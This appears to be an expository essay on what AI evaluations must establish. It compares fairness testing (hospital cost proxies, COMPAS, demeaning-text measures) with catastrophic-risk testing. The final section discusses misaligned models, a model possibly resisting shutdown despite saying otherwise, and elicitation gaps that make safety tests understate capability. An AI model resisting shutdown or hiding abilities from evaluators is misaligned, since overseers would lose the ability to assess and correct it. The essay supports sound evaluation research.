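# What must an AI evaluation establish? Measurement validity in fairness and catastrophic-risk testing

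## Validity and the two communities that test AI for harm

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to learn how they behave and affect people, so that someone can decide whether to release, buy, restrict or withdraw them. Many evaluations test for harm. Two research communities specialize in this work, and they disagree about what makes such a test valid.

We can ask two questions about a hypothetical general-purpose chatbot with millions of users. Does it treat some groups of people worse than others? Could it help someone cause mass casualties, for instance by coaching them through making a biological weapon?

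To answer the question about groups, the developer might draw 10,000 conversations at random from a month of ordinary use and have trained readers mark each one in which the chatbot stereotypes the person asking or gives them less help than it should. Suppose the readers mark 30, or 0.3%, and most of the 30 involve people who write in a minority dialect. That result is useful for the question about groups but is almost no guide to the weapons question. If one conversation in a million comes from a would-be mass murderer, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, and that person may have been clumsy or easily discouraged.

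For the weapons question, the developer might instead give a team of biologists several weeks with the chatbot, its safeguards switched off, and ask how far a novice could get with its help. Suppose they conclude that the novice would get stuck at the same step as with a search engine. That finding is useful too, but the developer can't learn anything about dialects from it, because the biologists didn't use the chatbot as ordinary users do or compare one group of users with another.

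Both tests could be flawless. The trouble starts when someone cites either of them as evidence that the chatbot is "safe".

### Validity belongs to conclusions

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a measurement. Strictly speaking, it is therefore a property of how a test is used, not of the test itself. Psychologists worked this out in the 1950s, when they had many tests of traits such as anxiety but no agreed standard to check them against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support some inferences and not others.

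Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference with an imagined test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Anyone who wants to predict sweaty palms needs only that figure and a description of the sample. But someone who claims that the test measures *proneness to anxiety* is interpreting the scores and needs more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results would weaken the ambition explanation and give fairly strong support to the anxiety one. Psychologists call the concept being measured, here proneness to anxiety, a "construct".

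Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, extended the point in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). A score depends on who is responding and in what setting, as well as on the test items, so he treated whether its meaning carries over to other groups and settings as an empirical question that stays open. He also named two faults that he thought were present in every assessment. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the concept, or it can pick up something extraneous, as when a history exam penalises slow readers. A written biology quiz for our chatbot would have both faults if it left out laboratory technique and rewarded a model for having seen the questions in training.

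The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this way of thinking into a procedure, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine-learning benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes out the steps that lead from the score to the claim or decision, which Kane calls the interpretation or use argument. They then make the case for believing each step, which is the validity argument, because doubt about any one step is also doubt about the conclusion. For the dialect finding, the steps might be that the readers can recognise ill-treatment, that the 10,000 conversations resemble the rest of that month's, and that next month's users will resemble this month's. The conclusion would be that about 0.3% of next month's conversations will contain ill-treatment.

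On a rival view, validity depends on whether the instrument corresponds to something in the world. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the two views as compatible, since the rival view concerns what there is to measure and the other concerns how anyone could know that they had measured it.

### Reliability, and validity inside and outside the test

Reliability is a more modest property than validity. A measure is reliable if similar inputs, perhaps on different days, yield similar results. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) compare reliability to precision in statistics, and validity to freedom from bias. They describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York schoolteacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The scores were unreliable, because teachers do not change that fast. A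 measure can also be reliable but not valid, which is harder to spot. For example, a program that flags every chatbot reply mentioning a religion will flag the same replies every day, but it does not measure stereotyping.

Language models have reliability problems of their own. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, point to noisy results across ten runs of the same hard science questions, with the wording and format held constant. With too few runs, an evaluator can miss an ability the model has or report one it lacks.

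In their work on teaching research, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) separated internal validity (did the treatment make a difference in this particular experiment?) from external validity (to what other people, settings, treatments and measures does the effect extend?). They warned that the two often conflict. If an evaluator sends the chatbot the same scripted requests in two dialects, any difference in the replies must come from the dialect or from chance, but the result may not extend to real users, who do not talk in scripts.

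Paskov and colleagues adapt both terms to general-purpose AI. A result has internal validity if it is true of the model in the test setting and not caused by a flaw in the method, such as the way the questions were phrased. It has external validity if it is a good proxy for the model's behaviour elsewhere. Their example of poor external validity is Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with requests for harmful material. The test did not account for the fact that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by further training, so although the score may have been accurate for the model as Meta released it, it was a poor proxy for real-world risk.

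Researchers use the vocabulary of validity differently. Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity (whether a test captures its concept) as part of external validity, while Jacobs and Wallach use "construct validity" to cover everything except reliability.

### Seven lenses

Under that heading Jacobs and Wallach gather seven ways of checking a measurement:

- *Face validity*: do the scores look plausible at a glance?
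- *Content validity*: does the measure cover all of the concept, and nothing else?
- *Convergent validity*: do the scores agree with trusted measures of the same concept?
- *Discriminant validity*: do the scores track other concepts only as far as those concepts are really related?
- *Predictive validity*: do the scores predict related facts that were not built into the measure?
- *Hypothesis validity*: do the scores support substantive claims that researchers make about the concept?
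- *Consequential validity*: what happens when people use the scores, and is the result a world they want?

Each of these kinds of validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another. Their best example comes from American healthcare, where hospitals use statistical models to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Many of the models use a patient's expected costs as a stand-in for the patient's needs. Sicker people do cost more, which makes this look sensible at first, but costs also depend on access to care, so the measure has poor content validity. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest a high share. Black and white patients with the same expected costs were not equally healthy, and using the scores widened the disparity. A computer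 scientist who checked only whether the model predicted costs on fresh data could have missed all of this.

The lens of consequences is the contentious one. Messick, who did most to bring consequences into the theory, refused to make them a separate type of validity. He also made a distinction that matters for any test of AI, between harm from a faulty measurement, which is a problem for the people who built it, and harm from an accurate score that describes a real difference, which is a problem of social policy.

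### One template, two sets of answers

If validity depends on the conclusion, the evaluator has to say exactly what the conclusion is about. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, by Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2024), offers a template in which the evaluator measures the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. The template builds on a four-level account of measurement from political science. One of the paper's examples is a tutoring system's average performance in mathematics on questions from a Korean university entrance exam. Another is the prevalence of stereotyping (the share of cases in which it occurs) in the outputs of a conversational search system, as people in the United States now use it.

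Here is the template filled in for the imaginary chatbot.

| | Does it treat some groups worse? | Could it help someone cause a mass-casualty event? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Prevalence, and the gap in prevalence between groups | The greatest uplift anyone gets: how much better they do with the chatbot than with the help they would otherwise have |
| Concept | Stereotyping or worse service | Practical help with making a weapon |
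| Instances | Single replies, each with the message that prompted it | Whole projects, in which a person works with the chatbot for days or weeks |
| Population | Ordinary conversations, as people use the chatbot now | Attempts that determined people could plausibly make, with extra tools and without safeguards |

The two columns have no entry in common. The concepts were bound to differ, but the other three rows account for more of the difference between the tests. The estimand is the exact quantity a score should estimate, and the target population is the full set of cases that quantity concerns. For the question about groups, the estimand is a share or a difference between shares. Random sampling suits it well because every conversation counts equally and a larger sample reduces the error. For the weapons question, the estimand is closer to a maximum, and a random sample may miss the case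 that sets it.

A method that suits one question can therefore give a badly wrong answer to the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this error in one direction. They imagine a search company that has learned from red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking a system into bad behaviour, that its product can stereotype people. The company now wants to know how often this happens in typical use. If it counts failures in the red team's transcripts, it will vastly overestimate the rate. By the same reasoning, a company that looks only at typical use will underestimate what a skilled attacker can extract.

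Even the choice of whether an instance is a reply alone or a reply with its question can change a result. Readers may judge a reply harmless on its own but decide that it stereotypes once they see the question it answered.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't help evaluators decide what to measure or which decisions a result should inform. Two evaluators could each fill in one column of the template carefully and still disagree about which column a regulator should use.

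### Where the two communities came from

Sociotechnical-harms evaluation, part of the wider field of "AI ethics", tests for discrimination, stereotyping and other social harms. It treats the system, its users and its setting as a whole. Frontier-risk evaluation, part of the wider field of "AI safety", tests the most capable models for abilities or tendencies that could lead to catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller (2025) sketch the history of both fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

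On their account, AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers look at systems already in use and tend to attribute failures to historical inequities that the systems encode and spread. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human life. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into an engineering agenda, including how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, has strongly influenced the field. AI safety researchers tend to attribute failures to badly specified objectives.

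These histories left each side with its own idea of good evidence. On the safety side, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, says researchers must give evidence that hazardous behaviour is *absent*, even under attack, and must bound the worst outcome rather than report the average. For that purpose, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%. On the ethics side, Jacobs and Wallach wrote for the main conference on fairness in computing and took their tools from psychology, education and political science, where researchers usually measure something contested in a population of people.

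The match between community and method is loose, though. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six traditions. Researchers in the benchmarking tradition usually report averages, while those in the "evals" tradition often look for worst cases. But benchmarkers frequently test for safety as well as fairness, and people who run evals sometimes test for fairness. The survey also found that people use the same terms to mean different things. A regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a firm may want to know whether the system can do the firm's paperwork.

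The two communities also feel some ill will toward each other. Critics of AI safety say that talk of unlikely catastrophes draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics reply that "justice" is too vague a goal for engineers to build toward.

### How separate they are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with two or more of these papers. In this network, 83.1% of the links joined authors of the same category,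 more than chance would produce.

That is decent evidence of two literatures with few papers in common. The evidence for the more dramatic findings is weaker. Roytburg and Miller stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels over the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. The dependence on a few well-connected people therefore seems to be mostly a feature of the network as a whole.

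Their figures on distance need similar care. They show that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were assigned at random. But the share is only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6% for pairs within safety. An ethics researcher is, if anything, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent gap between the fields may therefore reflect sparse co-authorship within ethics.

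In the network, 51% of authors count as "mixed", which does not suggest two entirely separate groups. However, an author needs only one keyword from the other side's list to count as mixed, and prolific authors have more chances to use one. The lists also cover topics far beyond evaluation, including copyright and deepfakes under ethics and formal verification under safety. Roytburg and Miller assert that the empirical standards of the two fields have almost no overlap, with red-teaming on one side and audits for embedded bias on the other. They may be right, but they counted keywords and co-authors rather than the tests each field uses.

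## Testing for social harms: frequency, people and setting

Researchers who test for social harms want to know how often a harm occurs in real use, who suffers it, and what part the setting plays. By this standard, most quick tests of a model are not conclusive. The argument for the standard starts with systems that seemed accurate in tests but still harmed people.

### When a stand-in goes wrong

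Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature arise because developers measured one thing and treated the result as a measurement of another. The developers of the hospital models that use costs as a stand-in for needs do this in stages. The hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the developers assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and that these patients will also cost the most. They then predict each patient's future costs from past costs, which the hospital has on file, and treat the prediction as a measure of benefit.

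Using costs to measure health needs fails when access to care is unequal. Black patients in the United States have had worse access to care, so their care tends to cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the model ranks them lower.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used model and calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They cite industry estimates that health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

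The finding comes from one model at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The mechanism probably applies more widely, because it requires only unequal access to care and a model that predicts spending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this kind of error "label bias" and reports that predicting a more direct measure of medical need instead of spending made the model both more accurate and more equitable. Even the corrected model assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which may not be true of every programme.

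A stand-in can also fail when nobody disputes what the concept means. Britain's Universal Credit system sets benefits according to monthly income, which it measured by adding up the wages received within a month of a person's claim. Jacobs and Wallach retell an example from Human Rights Watch in which someone is paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April. The system could record this person's income as £2,000 a month and cut their benefits. The developers could have caught the error by checking whether a claimant's measured income changed with the date of the claim.

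### A concept with several meanings

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. By contrast, people broadly agree on what monthly income is.

Their best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. Julia Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for everyone, since Black and white defendants with high scores were equally likely to reoffend.

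Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The tool flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct and the tool catches 80% of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). Several researchers have shown that a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both Angwin's standard and Northpointe's when the groups reoffend at different rates.

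Someone therefore has to decide whether it is worse for a score to mean different things for different groups or for one group to bear more of the mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach say this is a dispute about values, and that conducting it in mathematics hides the choice from the defendants, who have the most at stake. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, goes further and treats such choices as hidden decisions about governance. For example, a firm that uses past salary to measure "employee quality" has in effect decided to carry existing pay gaps into its promotions, even if nobody at the firm is aware of having made that decision.

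Neither definition of fairness accounts for the gap between arrests and crimes. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. A tool could therefore treat two groups equally when predicting arrests but unequally when predicting crimes.

Some traditions in the social sciences say that researchers must settle on a single meaning for a disputed concept before they can measure it validly. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that evaluators state which meaning they have chosen. Their rule seems right, because the stricter one would prevent anyone from measuring fairness at all. But if evaluators can choose different meanings, two sound tests of the same chatbot may give different results on whether it is fair.

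### From a broad idea to a number

In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for choosing what a concept means and turning that meaning into a test. They adapt a four-level framework from political science and illustrate it by measuring how much of a language model's output demeans social groups.

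The top level is the *background concept*, which covers every social group and everything anyone might mean by "demeaning". Evaluators narrow it into an explicit definition, the *systematised concept*. They might study women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and start by defining demeaning text as text with dehumanising or offensive associations. That definition is still too vague for two readers to apply in the same way, so the evaluators consult research in linguistics and social psychology and list recognisable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. They decide to count each pattern in each output and add up the counts. Adding the counts also involves a judgement, because three mild comparisons can then outweigh a single vicious one.

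After this conceptual work, the evaluators build a *measurement instrument*, a step called operationalisation. They decide who will read the outputs. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be subjected to them, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. The evaluators also write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run pilot studies and set up software to total the counts. Finally, they apply the instrument to a sample of outputs to obtain *measurements*.

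| Level | What the evaluators decide | An objection someone could raise |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Which broad idea to study | A user says that worse service matters more to her than demeaning text |
| Systematised concept | Which groups and patterns count, and how the counts combine | A colleague notices that no pattern covers slurs; people with disabilities say that the list should include calling them "inspirational" |
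| Instrument | Who reads the outputs, with what guidelines and software | An auditor finds a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total |
| Measurements | Which outputs to sample, and what the scores mean | An analyst finds that the scores rise with any hostile text, whether or not it demeans a group |

The objection about the word "inspirational" came up in practice, when Wallach and colleagues were designing evaluations in industry. A missing pattern and a software bug can both make a score too low, but different people are likely to notice them. Someone with a disability can challenge a list of patterns without being able to read code. If the evaluators go straight from a broad idea to a finished benchmark, their choices are recorded only in the code and the instructions to annotators, where few outsiders will find them.

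*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much work a good definition takes. It uses a distinction from the philosophy of language between the words someone utters, the act they perform by uttering them, and the effects that follow. The words "Can you pass the salt?" are used to make a request, and one effect may be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat demeaning a group as an act, and the entrenchment of a social hierarchy as its harmful effect. They list about three dozen patterns of stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. For example, calling the members of a group babies, asking why they are always whining and saying that they need discipline all treat adults as children, but a filter for insulting words might miss the question about whining. Praise can also be demeaning if it reduces people to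 their bravery in adversity.

Even this careful definition can be disputed. Corvi and colleagues count an output as erasing a group if, for example, it denies that the group exists. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) suggests that an empty reply might then count as an improvement on a denial. That would be odd because, as Corvi and colleagues recognise, erasure often means leaving people out. A chatbot that never mentioned a group could get a perfect score on every reply. Evaluators could detect the omission only by looking at many replies together, but Corvi and colleagues consider only particular behaviours. Writing the definition down was still useful, because it let a critic find this gap without running a test.

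The four levels help people locate a disagreement, but they do not determine whose view should prevail. If women and people with disabilities want different patterns on the list, the evaluators still have to decide. Wallach and colleagues also admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence of validity is enough, though they ask for more when the stakes are higher.

### Why a new setting needs new evidence

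Suppose the evaluators have shown that their instrument gives a good estimate of how often ordinary users see demeaning text, and the developer then uses it as a filter to block every output with a high score. Wallach and colleagues warn that such a filter may block replies that people with disabilities want when they ask for advice on writing about their own lives. A few such mistakes would barely affect an estimate of prevalence, but they matter a great deal to the people whose replies are blocked. The earlier validation is therefore little evidence that the same instrument works as a filter.

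Evaluators often reuse tests built for other settings or purposes. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, note that developers typically train hate-speech classifiers on conversations between two people, for example on social media, but hate speech may look different when one party is a machine. They also discuss WinoBias, which researchers built for the narrow task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly use it to assess "bias" in text generators, and it has inspired tests of image generators. Reuse saves money and makes results easier to compare, but evaluators have to check each time whether the new users, outputs and purposes resemble those the test was built for.

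### Capability, interaction and systemic impact

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, take their main idea from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to examine each component separately and add up the results. That method breaks down when people and software interact in many ways, because an accident can arise from the combination even if every part works as its designers intended. The paper therefore divides evaluation into three layers, with misinformation as its running example:

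- *Capability*: does the model produce false statements?
- *Human interaction*: do people believe those statements, and does it help to label them as AI-generated?
- *Systemic impact*: what happens to public knowledge and to trust in shared sources of information?

"Capability" here covers anything that evaluators can detect in the model and its outputs, including stereotypes. Frontier-risk evaluators usually use the word only for what a model is able to do.

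A capability result is not enough to establish systemic impact. Imagine two chatbots that each make a false statement in 2% of their replies. One helps novelists with their plots, and the other summarises the news for readers who assume it is right. The second is likely to mislead many more people. The harm also depends on whether the country has fact-checkers the public trusts. A longer test of either chatbot would make the 2% estimate more precise, but it would give no information about the readers or the fact-checkers.

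Some effects appear only across many outputs. If millions of people draft stories with the same model, each story may be good while the stories become more alike. Other effects are too rare to find in a laboratory study. If a chatbot changes the mind of one user in 10,000, a study of 1,000 people will probably miss it, but among 500 million users it would change the minds of 50,000.

The same reasoning limits what a bad score can show. A model that produces many false statements may do little damage if people check them. Claiming that it harms society requires evidence about society, which is hard to get. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues give the example of social media and teenage eating disorders, where people suspected a link long before they had evidence for it. Corvi and colleagues say that a system's outputs alone are not enough to measure harm to people's ability to take part in public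 debate, and that researchers would probably have to study people's behaviour over time.

Few evaluators have met this standard. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite figures showing that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published at model release and 248 sources from after release. They found that developers reported little about social impacts and that their reporting on bias was declining. Outside researchers covered bias more widely and more rigorously, but they cannot report with authority on matters such as the working conditions of content moderators. Interviews with developers suggested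 that they give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators care about them.

Developers may test more than they publish. But Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how a system is deployed, so the sparse record they describe mostly covers the capability layer, where testing is easiest.

### Lessons from cars and medicines

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue that older industries faced similar difficulties and made progress by measuring performance in the real world, revising their measures and funding institutions to do this work.

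The car industry at first blamed accidents on drivers, and the remedies were lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. As people kept dying, attention turned to seatbelts and "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash. In Europe, the concept later included the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Evidence from real accidents therefore changed what people meant by a safe car and how they tested for one. A 2015 report by the American road-safety agency estimated that 613,501 lives had been saved between 1960 and 2012.

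In medicine, reports from ordinary use inform both advice and trials. An American database of adverse events helped researchers discover cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and officials adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. A database of medical device faults showed failures that varied by race, which informed new guidelines on who should take part in trials. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues imagine a similar process for AI. A developer might learn from monitoring that the code a model writes works but that users often misunderstand it, and could then add a legibility test before the next release.

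This kind of testing would take money. In 2022, running HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Researchers could run an older generation of benchmarks on a laptop within a few hours. HELM also tests only models. Studying people as they use models for months would be slower and need different skills.

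The comparison with other industries is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges. A chatbot has no fixed purpose, may answer the same question differently each time, and can develop a relationship with a user in unexpected ways. A car crash is also much easier to recognise and count than a demeaning remark.

### Does evidence from real use come too late?

Engineers made cars safer partly by studying crashes. Each crash was a tragedy, but engineers could still improve the design afterwards. They would not have that chance after a disaster that kills millions of people, so learning from accidents seems badly suited to preventing such a disaster.

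Records of real use also cover only what people have already done. Suppose nobody has yet connected our imaginary chatbot to laboratory software and given it a month-long project. The developer could read every conversation on file without learning whether the chatbot would succeed, even though it might have had the ability since its release.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues acknowledge a tension they call Collingridge's dilemma: as people learn more about a technology's effects, they become less able to change its direction. Developers can ease the problem by updating software after release, but only in copies they still control.

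Weidinger, Raji and colleagues reply that evaluators can measure real-world performance without waiting for harm. Drug companies test in stages, starting before any patient takes the drug, and aircraft designers use simulations before anyone flies. These tests are relevant to the real world because of the conclusions they support, and researchers can gather the evidence beforehand. Evaluators also need not work through the three layers in order. Before release, evaluators can inspect training data, run experiments on how people respond to false statements, and study the economic effects of comparable technologies. If a system has no fixed purpose, they can imagine how people might use it and begin with the riskiest uses.

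This is a good reply for many social harms. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital model by comparing patients' scores with signs of illness. A hospital with suitable records could have made the same comparison before using the model to choose any patients. Testing before use matters because social harms can be irreversible too, at least for the person who suffers them, such as a patient who misses a year of extra care.

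The reply is weaker when evaluators have nothing comparable to study. Wallach and colleagues consider how to estimate the amount of demeaning text in typical use of a system that has no users yet. Evaluators can't sample its conversations, and they can't simply feed it messages that people sent to an older system, because what people type depends on the replies they have just received. They can simulate users, but they must then show that the simulated users behave like real ones, and the most direct evidence for that would come from releasing the system. A trial with a small group of users can help if the harm is common and mild, but it is less useful if the harm requires a rare, determined person, who probably won't be in the trial.

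Weidinger, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected side effects and unapproved uses of medicines are nearly impossible to anticipate before release, so they propose continued monitoring. This worked for the vaccine because doctors could recognise the condition, people reported it, and officials could change their advice in time to protect others. With an irreversible catastrophe, officials might not be able to act in time.

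The sociotechnical approach allows evaluators to look for abilities that nobody has used. Wallach and colleagues let evaluators choose hostile use as their target population, and Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues include adversarial testing in the capability layer. But testers have to search hard enough, and in roughly the right places, and Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues concede that evaluations do not cover failures that nobody anticipates. If testers miss a form of stereotyping, users may complain and the developer can correct it in the next version, but if they miss an ability to help with a biological weapon, they may not find out until someone has used it.

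## Testing for catastrophic risk: what a model could do

Frontier-risk evaluators want to find a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. They ask what a model could do if someone used it to try to cause a disaster, or if it acted against its developers' wishes.

### Capability and propensity

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out this standard. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. The paper defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable shock to the social and political order, such as a war between states.

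Evaluators test separately for capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. If a model writes a working cyberattack, it has demonstrated that capability. Propensity is harder to establish, because the evaluator wants assurance that the model will behave well in many different settings. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

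They list nine dangerous capabilities a model could have: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. The riskiest scenarios combine several of these, and people can sometimes supply whatever the model lacks, for example by buying chemicals that it cannot buy itself.

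Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The developer may still release a highly dangerous model, but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it will behave as intended.

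When a product is popular, it is safe to assume that someone will misuse it. In the earlier example of an imaginary chatbot, one conversation in a million came from a would-be mass murderer. If people hold 50 million conversations with it a day, 50 of them are with such a person, and the developer does not know which 50. Misalignment is a more speculative assumption. Shevlane and colleagues expect it to be the hardest thing to test for, which is a reason to work out how much damage a misaligned model could do.

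The rule also applies whatever the product's intended use. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a setting that looks harmless. For example, if a homework helper can design a pathogen, someone could use it to do so. Many proposals for regulating AI, including the European law then in draft, concentrated instead on risky uses such as hiring or policing.

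They exclude two kinds of harm. The first is structural risk, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with politics, the economy and society. Testing a model reveals less about these risks because so many of their causes lie outside it. The second is harm from models that do important jobs badly, for which they think existing tests of accuracy and robustness are the most relevant. They call both kinds important but exclude them because new tests of dangerous abilities would add little. Still, the exclusions are large, and they cover cases like the hospital model that used costs as a stand-in for needs, which had none of the nine abilities and which nobody misused.

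### From a threat model to a decision

A developer who uses this standard to make a decision about a particular model starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause a catastrophe, with what resources and by which route. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, includes a threat model in which a novice with a basic technical background wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI divides the biological route into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each stage.

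OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the AI ability that could cause it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning the same people could not have caused it as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the car industry's method of learning from crashes would fail.

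The next step is to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers its Claude models, sets one for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering would count as a basic technical background. A separate threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds.

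Specifying the attacker makes a threshold much easier to test, because the same model can greatly improve a student's chances of success without helping a professor. "Significantly" is still vague, and two careful evaluators could disagree about it just as they could about "demeaning".

Evaluators cannot let a student build a weapon to see whether it works, so they must test something else and argue that it is close enough. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies by outside evaluators. Uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model, resemble the threat more closely.

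Elicitation, which means getting a model to do as well as it can, is the step that most distinguishes this kind of testing. Suppose evaluators score a model's help with a task from 0 to 100. The model scores 30 when they simply ask, 45 when they tell it to reason in steps, and 60 when they also give it software tools. They should report 60, because an attacker would use whatever works best.

But an attacker might find a method that scores 75. The evaluators know the highest score among the methods they tried, and they want to know the highest score among all the methods open to attackers. If attackers could use every method the evaluators tried, the second score must be at least as high as the first. The tests therefore give a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, but the evaluators need an upper bound, a level that no attacker will exceed.

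The gap between what a test shows and what a model can do can be large. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could improve its performance significantly. The model itself had not changed, so an evaluator who tested it at the outset would have reported, in good faith, that it lacked abilities it already had.

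Evaluators can narrow the gap by giving themselves advantages that an attacker may lack. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it should also try further training, because anyone could then modify them. Evaluators aim to match the attacker in the threat model, so a test about students need not allow for everything a government laboratory could do. Even so, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

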